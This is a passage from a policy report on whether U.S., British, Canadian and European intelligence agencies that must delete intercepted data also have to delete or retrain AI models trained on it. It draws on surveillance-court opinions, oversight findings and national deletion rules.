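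If the CIA trains a copy of the NSA model further, the copy's weights will usually stay close to the original's, so inspectors who find it may recognize where it came from. A small model distilled from the NSA model's answers is harder to trace, because its weights need not resemble the NSA model's. The small model's log may be complete and accurate but contain no intercepts, because the model was trained on generated answers, though one of those answers could repeat the bookkeeper's invoice number.

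The record for each model therefore has to name every model that supplied its starting weights or its training text. After a purge of the 400 messages, inspectors could follow those links from the NSA's model to the CIA's version and then to any small model trained on either one's answers. If an engineer leaves out a link, the inspectors may never examine the models that come after it.

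## What U.S. oversight bodies found about purging and retention

Inspectors can follow a purge from the NSA's model to its copies only if the agency knows where its data has gone, which it has not always known for ordinary files. In 2015 the surveillance court found that the NSA had kept some information in secondary systems for more than four years after it should have purged it. In three other cases, the agency could not separate data it was allowed to keep from data it was not, and deleted most or all of a collection. A fine-tuned model presents both problems, because staff may overlook it during a purge and cannot isolate the purged messages in its weights even if they remember it.

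### Data the purges missed

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, examined Section 702 in 2014. It found that one of the NSA's main destruction rules rarely led to destruction. The rule required analysts to destroy a message about an American once they recognized that it clearly had no intelligence value and was not evidence of a crime. This rarely happened partly because one analyst cannot easily tell that a message is worthless to every other analyst. Someone who read the bookkeeper's email about a late invoice might leave it in the database until it reached the five-year age-off limit. Most deletion therefore happens at that limit, and a model that outlasts it weakens the protection that Americans mainly depend on.

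Purges of specific items have also been incomplete. In an opinion of 6 November 2015, Judge Thomas Hogan of the surveillance court wrote that he was "extremely concerned" about information the NSA had failed to purge from secondary systems. He also criticized the government for going four years without explicitly telling the court that the agency still had it. Judge Rosemary Collyer's opinion of 26 April 2017 again dealt with data that had stayed in such systems after the NSA should have purged it.

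These were ordinary records, which staff can delete once they find them. A purge list helps only in systems that check it. Engineers could easily leave a training set, a saved version of the weights or a finished model outside those systems, especially if they thought of the model as software rather than a store of intercepts.

The court has forced deletions by applying the law that makes it a crime to use unlawfully acquired information. In 2010 the government wanted to use all the internet metadata the NSA had collected under one program, including kinds the court had not authorized. Judge John Bates ruled that officials could not use information they knew, or had reason to know, came from unauthorized surveillance, and that the court had no power to permit what the statute made a crime. He let them use the rest. In May 2011, in a separate case, the court ordered the government to destroy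 information from unauthorized surveillance.

The 2010 ruling concerned stored records, so it does not settle whether running a model trained on unauthorized messages counts as using them.

An agency with a model trained on the whole Section 702 collection would probably learn of targeting mistakes often. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the Board's staff, puts the NSA's compliance with its targeting rules at 99.82 percent or better from June 2021 to November 2024. The figures come from the Justice Department and ODNI's twice-yearly assessments. The rate is based on the ratio of incidents to the average number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers under collection. Incidents include wrongly chosen targets and delays in stopping collection, as well as paperwork errors.

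If each of the 349,823 targets in 2025 had only one identifier, a 0.18 percent incident rate would mean about 630 incidents in six months. If one in ten led to a purge, the NSA would have about 63 purges in that period, or more than two a week, even though the program follows its targeting rules almost perfectly. Repeating the six-hour fine-tuning run for each purge would take about 15 hours a week on eight chips. Testing every new version and replacing the old copies would be a greater burden, so the agency would have a strong reason to handle purges in monthly batches.

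The staff gave no comparable rate for how completely agencies carry out purges, so outsiders can estimate how often agencies must purge data but not how often they fail to do so.

### Collections the NSA discarded whole

When data the NSA was allowed to have was mixed with data it was not, the agency sometimes deleted far more than the part it should not have had. Two cases involved "upstream" collection, which takes internet traffic from telecommunications networks instead of from email providers. The equipment sometimes captured a bundle of messages, such as the contents of an inbox screen, because one message in it mentioned a target, and the equipment could not collect that message alone.

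In October 2011 Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the NSA's upstream collection was acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic messages a year, and that the agency's minimization procedures for it were inadequate. The NSA tightened its rules for new data, and in 2012 it decided to purge all the upstream data it could identify as acquired before 31 October 2011. The need to identify the data matters for models because a message in a training set may have lost the label that shows how the agency collected it.

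In April 2017, after disclosing that analysts had run prohibited searches for Americans in upstream data, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. It acknowledged that this change would also lose some other messages it wanted. It also announced that it would delete the vast majority of the upstream internet data it already held. The government told PCLOB in 2025 that it had not resumed collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

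The largest such deletion concerned telephone records. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower program, which worked in steps:

1. The surveillance court approved a phone number that the government reasonably suspected of a connection to international terrorism.
2. Telephone companies gave the NSA records of that number's calls, known as the first hop.
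3. The NSA sent the numbers in those records back to the companies.
4. The companies returned records of those numbers' calls, the second hop.

The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. If a suspect's number had been in contact with 100 others, and each of those with 100 more, one approval could produce records on about 10,000 numbers. ODNI counted 151 million records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, including duplicates, from about 40 targets each year.

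In early 2018, NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data. The agency's general counsel, Glenn Gerstell, told The New York Times that some first-hop numbers were wrong but looked like any other phone numbers. The NSA had sent these numbers back to the companies and received second-hop records that it had no authority to collect. Once those records were in the database, the agency could not reliably tell them from the others.

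On 23 May 2018, the NSA began deleting every call record it had obtained under the program since 2015. It announced the deletion on 28 June, explaining that it was "infeasible to identify and isolate properly produced data." It had consulted the Justice Department and ODNI, and the Justice Department had notified the surveillance court. The agency also reviewed its intelligence reports to confirm that they relied on properly obtained records.

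The NSA believed it had fixed the cause and kept the program running. But it received unauthorized records again in October 2018, according to documents that the American Civil Liberties Union later obtained. In early 2019 the agency suspended the program.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program Under the USA Freedom Act* found no evidence that anyone had intentionally misused the program. It also found that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of those reports gave the FBI information it did not have from other sources, and one of the two led the FBI to open an investigation.

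### Whether the 2018 deletion is a precedent for discarding a model

The 2018 decision supports the principle that if an agency cannot separate the data it may keep from the data it may not, it should stop using any of it. A model's weights fit that description better than the call records did, because the records were at least separate entries in a database, even if nobody could tell which ones the agency was allowed to keep.

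But an agency that discards a model is better off afterwards, because it may still be able to identify the bad messages in the training set. The table compares the 2018 deletion with the two kinds of model discussed earlier. It assumes that an hour of computing on one chip costs $2.

| | Call records, 2018 | Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 400-billion-parameter model trained from scratch |
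|---|---|---|---|
| Could staff identify the bad data? | No | Yes, if they have a list of the training messages | Yes, if they have a list of the training messages |
| What could they rebuild from good data already in hand? | Nothing | The whole model, while they still hold the other messages | The whole model, while they still hold the other data |
| Rough cost | About $100 million for the program over four years | About $100 for one training run | About $50 million for one training run |

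Discarding the fine-tuned model's old weights would be a much smaller loss than the one the NSA accepted in 2018. Staff time for testing would cost far more than the computing. With the large model, the NSA would give up something closer in cost to the entire call-records program, and the next purge might require it to do so again. The 2018 case offers little support for repeating such a loss over a single email.

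The low value of the call records also made the decision easier. The program had produced 15 reports, and an agency would defend a model that analysts used every day much more strongly. But the NSA has given up more useful data too, as the upstream deletions show. In 2011 upstream collection supplied about 9 percent of the internet communications the agency acquired under Section 702, and officials considered it valuable.

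These cases have limited legal weight. The NSA itself decided in 2018 to delete every record, and no published ruling required it to do so. A court could still cite that decision if the agency later argued that it did not have to give up a useful tool merely because some of the data in it was improper.

In the 2018 cleanup, the NSA could recheck its reports because there were few of them and analysts could trace each one to particular call records. This would be harder with a fine-tuned model, because nobody can trace its answers to training messages in that way. If analysts had used the model for a year before a purge, the agency would need saved prompts and answers to find reports that might contain something from the 400 messages. It could then give the same prompts to a model trained without those messages and compare the answers.

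### What the Board has and has not examined

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the public body best placed to ask whether agencies have trained models on intercepted communications, because its members and staff can see classified programs. Its 2014 report gave the first full unclassified account of Section 702. The Board was divided over its 2023 report, which updated that account and described serious problems with FBI searches for information about Americans.

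Members of the Board had already disagreed about machine learning. In December 2020 the Board completed a classified review of XKEYSCORE, a system that NSA analysts use to search internet traffic. Travis LeBlanc, a member who voted against the report, complained in a statement released in 2021 that the Board had not properly examined the system's use of technologies such as artificial intelligence and machine learning. Because the review is classified, outsiders cannot judge how fair his criticism was. But his statement shows that a member with access to the program thought the subject deserved attention five years before the Board's latest report.

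In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the Board's members, including LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist. That left the Board with one member, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Staff have been able to finish projects that the full Board had approved, but the Board cannot vote for a new review of AI training without a quorum.

One of the later projects, published in September 2025, reviewed agencies' policies under Executive Order 14086, which President Biden issued in 2022 to add privacy safeguards to signals intelligence. According to PCLOB staff, the order requires agencies to apply generally the same retention and sharing standards to foreigners' personal information as to Americans'. This requirement matters for a model trained only on messages between foreigners. The NSA's Section 702 procedures leave most such messages to other laws and policies, but personal information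 in them, such as the freight agent's, may still have a retention limit.

The April 2026 staff report on Section 702 does not discuss artificial intelligence, purging or age-off, and it mentions retention only in passing. This is partly because the Board approved the project in December 2024 to examine what had changed since 2023, and the staff concentrated on targeting, searches and accountability. They left out procedural changes that they considered minor and concluded raised no new privacy issues. They also gave the White House, Congress and the agencies a classified version with significant additional information. The omissions in the public version are therefore poor evidence about whether any agency has trained a model on intercepts.

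The report describes gaps in the FBI's records of its own systems. The FBI could not show how a 2021 change to its search system had affected searches for foreigners, because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff, and nobody had been able to reconstruct the data. It also could not supply figures from earlier years for searches run in batches or for searches involving politicians, journalists and religious figures. In May 2025 ODNI concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to install near-real-time monitoring of its Section 702 systems within a year.

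These records concern FBI searches, not NSA purges. But a purge can come years after training, when the agency may have replaced the computers and the engineers may have left. If the FBI had fine-tuned a model in 2021 and kept training records no better than these, it might not have been able to tell in 2026 whether the training set included a particular account's messages.

The same report describes a more encouraging example of supervision by the surveillance court. In 2024 Congress allowed agencies to use Section 702 against international drug trafficking. The court approved the new certification in February 2025 but rejected the NSA's and CIA's minimization procedures for it. The law allows agencies to treat information about an American as foreign intelligence only if it is *necessary* to protect against a listed threat, and the judge thought the procedures did not make that clear. Drug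 investigations were likely to collect many details about Americans' crimes that would be relevant to a prosecution but not meet this test.

The judge gave the agencies 30 days to correct the procedures. The revised procedures required staff to document why it was necessary to keep or share an American's information. The court approved the new version in April 2025 and ordered the government to report on staff training, provide quarterly statistics and submit random samples of searches with their justifications and results.

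A judge could supervise trained models in much the same way. The court could require a list of every model trained on Section 702 data, the age-off dates of the data and the results of tests on a random sample of purged messages. It could do this without first deciding everything that "retain" covers. But the government would have to tell the court about the models, or a judge would have to ask.

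That supervision also depends on collection remaining under the court's authority. The Congressional Research Service describes a June 2026 letter in which two Republican Senate committee chairs asked the administration to find other ways of collecting intelligence after Section 702 lapsed and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. Data collected under such an order would probably come under guidelines that no court approves each year.

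### Searches that nobody counted

The court's recent rulings on search tools show how a technical step can escape a rule for years because officials do not think the rule's definition covers it. The FBI's main storage system for intercepts had included a "participants filter" since 2014. After a search, the filter's drop-down menu listed people who had been in contact with the targets and how many times each appeared in the results. Staff could then select someone and read that person's messages.

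Suppose a search for the freight agent's address returned 900 messages. An FBI analyst could use a filter to pick out the Ohio bookkeeper and read only her messages. The system required no justification or supervisor's approval, and it kept no record of the choice, because the FBI regarded the filter as a way to sort results it already had.

Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter during a visit to an FBI field office in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that each selection was a new query, and the FBI switched the filter off. Later that year the FBI turned on a rebuilt version that records each selection and applies the usual query requirements. The department informed the court of both steps.

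PCLOB staff consider the past risk to privacy minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. The Justice Department likewise thought that "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches would have met the general standard. These points are reasonable with regard to access, since the analyst could have found the bookkeeper's messages by scrolling through all 900. But the rules on searching for Americans also govern the decision to single someone out. A valid reason to search for a weapons supplier may not justify reading everything he received from one American.

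The FBI's official total of 5,518 searches for Americans in 2024 is best read as a minimum, because nobody can now count how often staff used the old filter. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) therefore treats both that total and the reported improvement in compliance as incomplete.

In its opinion of 17 March 2026, the court renewed the Section 702 certifications but again objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on raw data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power*. According to the administration's unclassified talking points, the court found that the proposed approach for certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies." The White House had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problems.

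Press accounts go further than the talking points. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), WIRED reported in October that the court objected to the filters because they let analysts find Americans' messages in the raw data without the required approvals, justifications and record-keeping. The Brennan Center, relying on newspaper reports, says the FBI tool is different from the filter the bureau switched off in 2025. If that is right, the 2025 totals are incomplete too, and not only for the FBI. The court's opinion might describe the tools more narrowly than these accounts do.

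Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) distinguishes the March opinion from a secret interpretation of the surveillance law that Senator Wyden had warned about. Some reporters had wrongly assumed the opinion was about that interpretation. No public account connects either to training AI models.

The Justice Department is appealing the ruling. Nextgov/FCW reported this in April, relying on one unnamed source and crediting The New York Times with the news. Senator Alex Padilla later mentioned an appeal against the parts of the ruling that limit the filtering tools, in a written question to the nominee for Attorney General. In a floor speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Wyden objected that past administrations had worked with the court to fix such problems, while this one was appealing so that it would never have to. The government may instead believe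 that the court misread the definition of a query, but outsiders cannot assess that argument without the opinion. No decision on the appeal has become public.

None of the opinion has become public either. At the end of April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for its release within 15 days, in a letter that Sen. Wyden's office published. Wyden (2026) told his colleagues on 3 June that the administration had refused, and directed them to a secure room to read his classified summary. In July, senators asked Todd Blanche, now Attorney General, in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the legal deadline in September, and he answered "Yes." Wyden and Senator Schiff then set a deadline of 6 November for an explanation of the delay. EPIC requested the opinion in October and sued when ODNI did not respond. By 4 December 2026, the opinion had been secret for 262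 days, whereas ODNI released the March 2025 opinion after 178.

The definition of a query at issue in the filter cases could also matter for models. The NSA, FBI, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center define a query as using one or more terms "to retrieve the unminimized contents or noncontents" of Section 702 information from an agency's system. A prompt that asks a fine-tuned model about the bookkeeper uses terms, but whether it retrieves unminimized information depends on whether the model contains any.

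Whether a model's weights contain intercepts affects both the duty to log searches and the duty to destroy data. If the NSA maintains that they don't, it can argue that it need not log prompts or purge the model. If they do, both duties likely apply. An agency would struggle to defend one answer for searches and the opposite answer for deletion.

The participants filter was in use for more than ten years before the Justice Department decided that using it was a query, and by then the FBI could not recover a record of its past use. An agency could likewise fail to keep records of what it trains models on. If a court ruled in 2036 that a model fine-tuned in 2026 had retained its training messages, unopened messages collected under the current certification would already have aged off in 2032. Unless the NSA had kept a list of the training data, nobody could work out whose messages were in the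 model.

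## Rules and oversight findings in Britain, Canada and Europe

The main laws on intelligence data in Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the European Union do not state whether an agency that deletes data must also delete a model it trained on that data. Britain has addressed training most directly, mainly by making it easier. Courts and watchdogs in each of these places have found that agencies kept data they should have deleted. A 2016 Canadian ruling most resembles the case of the Ohio bookkeeper's email, because the agency had destroyed people's messages but kept other information collected with those messages.

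### Britain's lighter rules for training data

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a bulk personal dataset is a collection of data, such as a telephone directory, mostly about people who do not interest the intelligence services and probably never will. MI5, MI6 and the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ generally need a warrant to keep such a dataset for analysis. A minister issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it.

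Parliament added a lighter regime in 2024. It applies to data in which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy" (*Bulk personal dataset authorisations*, 2024). The agency has to consider, among other things, the nature of the data and how far the people concerned made it public. The agency, not a minister, then authorizes the dataset. A Judicial Commissioner normally approves each decision, unless the dataset belongs to a category that a commissioner has already approved.

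AI training was part of the case for this change. Lord Anderson, a lawyer who had reviewed the Act for the government, summarized his conclusions in the House of Lords. He said the agencies had used machine learning for many years, for tasks such as translation and turning images into text (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

The old warrant system was poorly suited to training data. Agencies had to check each dataset for private details before applying, which is hard with text from billions of web pages. At MI5 the median time to obtain a new warrant was more than three months, and data scientists waited for permission to use standard training sets that any company could download. The Home Office argued that the safeguards were harming the development of new capabilities. Lord Anderson supported a lighter regime but wanted a judge to confirm in advance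 that the data qualified. The agencies estimated that the lighter regime would cover about 20 percent of the datasets held by MI5 and MI6, and about 8 percent of GCHQ's.

Britain has also disclosed more than the United States about what its agencies train. GCHQ researchers used bulk personal datasets to build a search model, then ran it on other data collected under warrant. The model let analysts search English and foreign-language documents together, even if they did not know the foreign language. MI5 has described using data obtained under the Act to help train software that detects firearms in images.

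The agencies say that engineers who build a model use the structure of the whole dataset and are not looking for anyone's record. This fairly describes what the engineers intend, but it does not establish what the finished weights contain.

### The clause on machine learning in the British code

The government's code of practice for the lighter regime, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), makes the agencies' argument part of the legal test. An agency may consider what it will use the data for when it judges how much privacy people can expect. The code's example is building and testing machine learning models. Data that would not normally qualify for the lighter regime may qualify if its "sole use" is developing capabilities.

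Lord Anderson thought the intended use might be relevant, but he did not pursue the point because the agencies had not presented a developed case for it. Two years later, the code included intended use.

Under the "sole use" condition, if a Judicial Commissioner approves a category of datasets for research and capability development, the agency cannot use those datasets for anything else without separate authorization. The condition applies to the datasets, but analysts may later use the trained model in investigations. If the model can reproduce records from the datasets, those analysts can read the data for a purpose the commissioner never approved. An agency that relies on this condition should therefore have to show that its model does not reproduce the records, though the code does not require such a test.

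The campaign group Privacy International objects to the regime as a whole. In its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, it argues that the idea of "low privacy" datasets conflicts with long-standing principles of privacy law and leaves out crucial safeguards.

The code's rules on deletion apply to models more easily than the NSA's do. An ordinary authorization lasts 12 months. Once an agency no longer has a necessary and proportionate reason to keep the data, it must schedule "all copies, extracts and summaries" for destruction. The code does not mention models here, but a model that recites a record arguably holds a copy or extract of it, and one that paraphrases the record may hold something like a summary.

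The British Act also defines destruction, which the NSA's procedures do not. It means deleting data so that access to it becomes impossible. The code allows steps that put data out of analysts' reach while it awaits destruction, so an output filter might be enough during that period, but it would not count as destruction.

An agency might answer that the code also lets staff keep something derived from a dataset after deleting the dataset itself. If staff reduce a bulk dataset to the people who may be of intelligence interest, they can keep using the smaller, targeted dataset after they delete the original. But the targeted dataset is lawful to keep because staff have removed most of the uninvolved people from it, whereas a model trained on the whole dataset has learned from all of them.

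The code also covers private information that an agency finds in data it thought was harmless. If GCHQ trained a model on public web pages and an analyst then found leaked medical records among them, the agency would have to stop anything "in the process of being done" with those records as soon as reasonably practicable. It would then have to remove them, and either delete them or seek a full warrant. A training run in progress would have to stop, but the code contains no instruction for a model that had already finished training.

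It recognizes that deleting even ordinary data can be difficult. Staff may have to take a system offline or check that they are deleting the right records, and an agency may keep data temporarily solely for that purpose. The same allowance could cover the days needed to retrain a model, but it would not justify leaving the old model in use.

Agencies must keep a list of the datasets they destroyed under the lighter regime in the previous 12 months. The code's record-keeping rules do not require a matching list of models. An inspector could therefore learn from an agency's records that a dataset had been destroyed without learning that models had been trained on it.

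### British rules for intercepted messages

The bookkeeper's email would usually fall outside all of this. If GCHQ intercepted it with a spreadsheet of 3,000 customers attached, the spreadsheet might look like a bulk personal dataset, but the interception rules would govern it because of how GCHQ obtained it. GCHQ could ask a minister to put it under the dataset rules instead, and a Judicial Commissioner would have to agree.

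Such a transfer could in principle bring intercepted data under the lighter regime for training. GCHQ would still have to show that the customers had a low expectation of privacy, perhaps by arguing that it would use their details only to build a model. That argument would be much weaker for a private business record than for a published directory. The minister can also keep some of the interception safeguards when approving a transfer.

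Under the interception rules, GCHQ must destroy every copy of a message once it has no relevant grounds for keeping it. For bulk interception, section 150 of the Act defines a copy to include extracts and summaries that identify the material as obtained under the warrant, as well as certain records of who sent or received the messages. A model's weights don't identify their training data as obtained under a warrant. A British government lawyer would therefore have a better argument for keeping a model than an NSA lawyer would, because the NSA must recall reports that contain purged information even when analysts have paraphrased it.

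Britain's wording is, oddly, stricter for public web pages than for private mail. The lighter regime's code requires the destruction of summaries whether or not they reveal their source. The interception rules were probably written with intelligence reports in mind, which agencies may need to keep and in which officials often conceal that a fact came from an intercept. Their drafters are unlikely to have considered a model that could reproduce the original message.

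General data protection law fills only part of this gap. It limits how long British intelligence services may keep personal data, but it has exemptions for national security. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) complains that even when British governments regulate AI, they keep exempting the agencies. The group acknowledges that it partly inferred how the agencies use AI from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. The evidence for the exemptions is firmer because the laws are public.

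### What the British watchdog examines

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees and inspects the agencies' use of these powers. In March 2025 his office defined which uses of AI it would examine. It is mainly interested in whether AI lets authorities investigate more people and whether it changes the intrusion on people's privacy, including the privacy of those who are not targets (IPCO, 2025).

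According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the scope includes AI that analyzes data obtained under the powers and AI that manages the retention, sharing or deletion of such data. Inspectors could therefore examine both a model that analyzes intercepts and a program that selects which ones to delete. The published summary does not mention data retained inside a model. An inspector could still ask about it, since a model fine-tuned on intercepts and used to analyze new ones falls within the scope.

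The commissioner's technical advisers have written a list of questions that could help. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) covers a model from the first idea to the use of its results. It is not the commissioner's policy or a legal test. Several questions bear on a purge:

- Are the retention and deletion policies for the datasets adequate and easy to implement?
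- How often will the agency retrain the model, and who checks that it does?
- Could fine-tuning leak data to the company that supplied the original model?
- Do the model's results become training data for another model without a person's involvement?

The last question would help inspectors find models that a purge might miss. But the panel asks about deleting the datasets and the results, not the trained model. The question on retraining could cover this if an agency tied its retraining schedule to the dates its data expires.

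The panel also asks whether more intrusion during training could mean less intrusion later. For example, a model trained on real intercepts might pick out relevant messages more accurately, so analysts would open fewer innocent ones. This is a good argument for some training on private data, but a weaker one for keeping every trained model, because an agency could get the same benefit from a model it retrains when it has to delete data.

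The commissioner has limited resources for technical checks. His office oversees about 600 public authorities and made 393 inspections in 2024. Its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, and the office warned that more cuts could reduce the number or depth of its inspections. To check models, it would also need people who know what to look for.

### What went wrong with deletion at MI5 and GCHQ

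MI5 had problems with ordinary deletion. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes serious failings in how the agency handled data obtained under warrant. Liberty and Privacy International brought a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In January 2023, the tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held data from late 2014 to April 2019 in systems that lacked proper safeguards for reviewing and deleting it. It also ruled that the Home Secretary had unlawfully approved warrants without making adequate inquiries.

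The tribunal declared this conduct unlawful but did not quash the warrants. The commissioner's earlier action may be a more useful example for AI. In April 2019 he approved new MI5 warrants on the basis of steps to deal with the problem. A commissioner could likewise approve new collection only after an agency had listed the models trained on its intercepts and explained how it would handle deletions. That would give the agency a reason to act without a court first having to decide what a model contains.

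In 2022 the commissioner's office also found that MI5 had kept some confidential lawyer-client material in breach of the Act, according to IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*. An agency must tell the commissioner if it wants to keep such material for any purpose other than destroying it. In 2024 agencies made 144 requests to keep it, and Judicial Commissioners approved 141. If an agency trained a model on a privileged email and the weights can reproduce it, the agency is arguably still keeping the email and should request approval.

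MI6 failed to delete some old files that may have been bulk personal datasets. It had never obtained warrants for them, so no warrant renewal prompted anyone to review them. A model could escape review in the same way if the agency did not regard it as a dataset.

In the latest case, Martin (2026) reported on 30 October, in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of USB sticks, hard drives, memory cards and other portable devices. Some may hold copies of data obtained under the Act. The commissioner was "very concerned" and criticized the time GCHQ had taken to investigate. GCHQ described this as a record-keeping problem and said it had since acted on all the recommendations. In the report, the commissioner did not allege that any device had reached an adversary.

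There is no public sign that any of the devices holds a model, but one easily could. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and a 40-million-parameter adapter takes up 80 MB. Both fit on an ordinary USB stick. Retraining the model on GCHQ's main computers would not change a lost copy.

### Canada's ruling on what remains after deletion

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) used court warrants to collect communications, many of them from people who had nothing to do with any threat. It destroyed the content of those communications but kept the associated data, such as phone numbers and email addresses, for use in an analysis center it had set up in 2006.

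In October 2016 Justice Simon Noël of the Federal Court held that CSIS had no authority to keep associated data about people unconnected to a threat. The statute limits CSIS to what is "strictly necessary," and he applied that limit to keeping information as well as collecting it. He also found that CSIS had breached its duty of candor by not properly informing the court about its retention program. CSIS then stopped using the data.

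Deleting the messages did not excuse the service, because it still had information about people it was not investigating. It kept that information in case analysis of the whole collection proved useful one day. An agency that trained a model on the bookkeeper's email and then deleted the file would be in a similar position if the model could still reveal whom she wrote to.

However, associated data is a set of records, and CSIS could find and delete each one. The ruling does not establish that a model contains information merely because training on it changed the model's weights. It does help answer whether an agency may keep information that remains in a model once someone has shown that it can be recovered.

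Parliament responded with a law, in effect since 2019, that lets CSIS keep some datasets about people who are not connected to a threat. Canadian and foreign datasets require different approvals, and a Federal Court judge must authorize keeping a Canadian one. A 2024 law lengthened several of the time limits.

The law defines a dataset as information stored electronically and "characterized by a common subject matter." This definition fits a list of travelers much better than a set of weights. The law also regulates "exploitation," meaning computational analysis to obtain intelligence that would not otherwise be apparent. Training a model to find hidden links between people could count as exploitation. Training a translator fits less well, because it produces a tool rather than intelligence.

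CSIS may keep the results of its searches and analysis if they meet the separate legal tests for keeping intelligence. It might call a trained model a result, but the exception fits a whole model poorly, even if it covers some of the model's answers. An official can read a report on two suspects and decide whether it is necessary to keep it, but nobody can make that judgment about a model trained on data from a million people.

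Compliance has been uneven. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency found that CSIS was applying the law in a way inconsistent with the statute. CSIS had kept information about Canadians that it should have destroyed in 2019, and had referred to some of it as recently as 2022. The review agency has since begun examining how Canada's security bodies use and govern AI.

### Dutch deletions and German reform

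Dutch law gave the two intelligence services at most a year and a half to decide whether data they had obtained with special powers, such as hacking, was relevant to their work. They had to delete any data they did not find relevant. The services declared everything in five bulk datasets relevant, although most of the people in them were of no interest. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained. In June 2022 the services' review committee, whose decisions on complaints are binding, ordered them to delete all five datasets.

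This decision bears on the argument that the NSA could extend the retention period for a million training messages as one "category." The Dutch services had also tried to justify keeping a huge collection with a single judgment about all of it. The committee did not accept that the value of the whole collection made each person's data relevant. The committee's reasoning would not apply directly to procedures that allow extensions by category, but a judge could ask how specific a category has to be.

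The order dealt with datasets, and the committee did not have to decide about a trained model. Analyses that staff had already built from the data raise a similar difficulty, because they would remain after the five datasets were deleted unless the services dealt with them separately. Keeping an analysis may be reasonable if it concerns a real target and staff can judge its relevance on its own. They could not judge a model trained on all five datasets that way.

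Another provision of Dutch law does mention models. It requires the heads of the services to look after the quality of their data processing, including the algorithms and models they use. This duty gives the review committee a reason to inspect models, but it sets no date for deleting them. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 also lets the services keep bulk datasets for longer, with permission that they must renew. Renewal would be a good time to ask which models were trained on the data.

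Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in October 2024 that parts of the law on monitoring international communications for cyber threats were unconstitutional, and gave lawmakers until the end of 2026 to replace them. One defect was that the law did not require the foreign intelligence service to keep its deletion records long enough. Inspectors would need those records to check a model's training set against past deletions.

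### Europol's plan to train on hacked messages

The EU case closest to training on intercepts involves Europol, which supports national police forces. Europol's rules do not apply to the intelligence services of EU countries. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has much stronger powers over Europol than most watchdogs have over spy agencies.

Police penetrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the FBI secretly ran another called Anom. According to Computer Weekly, Europol copied the data from these and a third operation into its own systems. The EncroChat data contained more than 60 million message exchanges and the Anom data more than 27 million. At 400 exchanges a day, one analyst would need about 870 working years to read both sets.

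Europol therefore planned to develop seven machine learning models with data from EncroChat, its first attempt to train its own algorithms. In September 2021 ten EDPS inspectors visited its headquarters to examine the project. If inspectors object this early, the agency can leave data out before training instead of having to repair a trained model.

In a separate decision in January 2022, the EDPS ordered Europol to delete data about anyone it had not linked to criminal activity. Police forces had sent Europol large datasets that included people with no known link to crime. Europol would have six months to check each new dataset and a year to deal with those it already held.

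Lawmakers soon weakened the order. An amended Europol Regulation took effect in June 2022 and gave the agency a way to keep using older data. The EDPS challenged those provisions, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2023, ruling that the EDPS was not entitled to bring it. Lawmakers can therefore undo a watchdog's strict deletion order, and an agency that expects the law to change has less reason to discard a useful model quickly.

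The same amendment set rules for Europol's research projects, including those that develop algorithms. Europol must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and erase it when the project ends or the data's retention period expires. It must also keep a full description of how and why it trained, tested and validated an algorithm. The amendment does not specify what happens to the algorithm itself. Such projects are usually meant to produce something that lasts, which suggests that lawmakers expected the algorithm to survive. They probably did not mean it to preserve the erased data.

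In November 2025 the EDPS published guidance for EU institutions on AI. EDPS (2025) says that data minimization and people's rights over their data may need technical controls, and leaves each institution to assess its own system. The guidance does not apply to national intelligence agencies. The GDPR largely does not apply to them either, so the EDPB's test of whether anyone could obtain personal data from a model would not bind them. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

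### The European Court of Human Rights on storage and destruction

The European Court of Human Rights can rule on surveillance by national intelligence agencies in its member countries, including Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. On 25 May 2021 it decided two cases on bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. It accepted that countries may intercept communications in bulk but required safeguards at every stage. Among other things, domestic law must limit the storage of intercepted material and state when the agency must erase and destroy it.

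The court described four stages, which were collecting the communications, applying search terms, having analysts examine the results, and keeping and using the final product. It thought the intrusion on privacy grew with each stage. Training a model resembles both the first and last stages. A program processes every message, as at the first stage, and no analyst reads them, so a government could call the intrusion slight. But the trained model is a product that the agency keeps and uses, as at the last stage, where the court expected the strongest safeguards.

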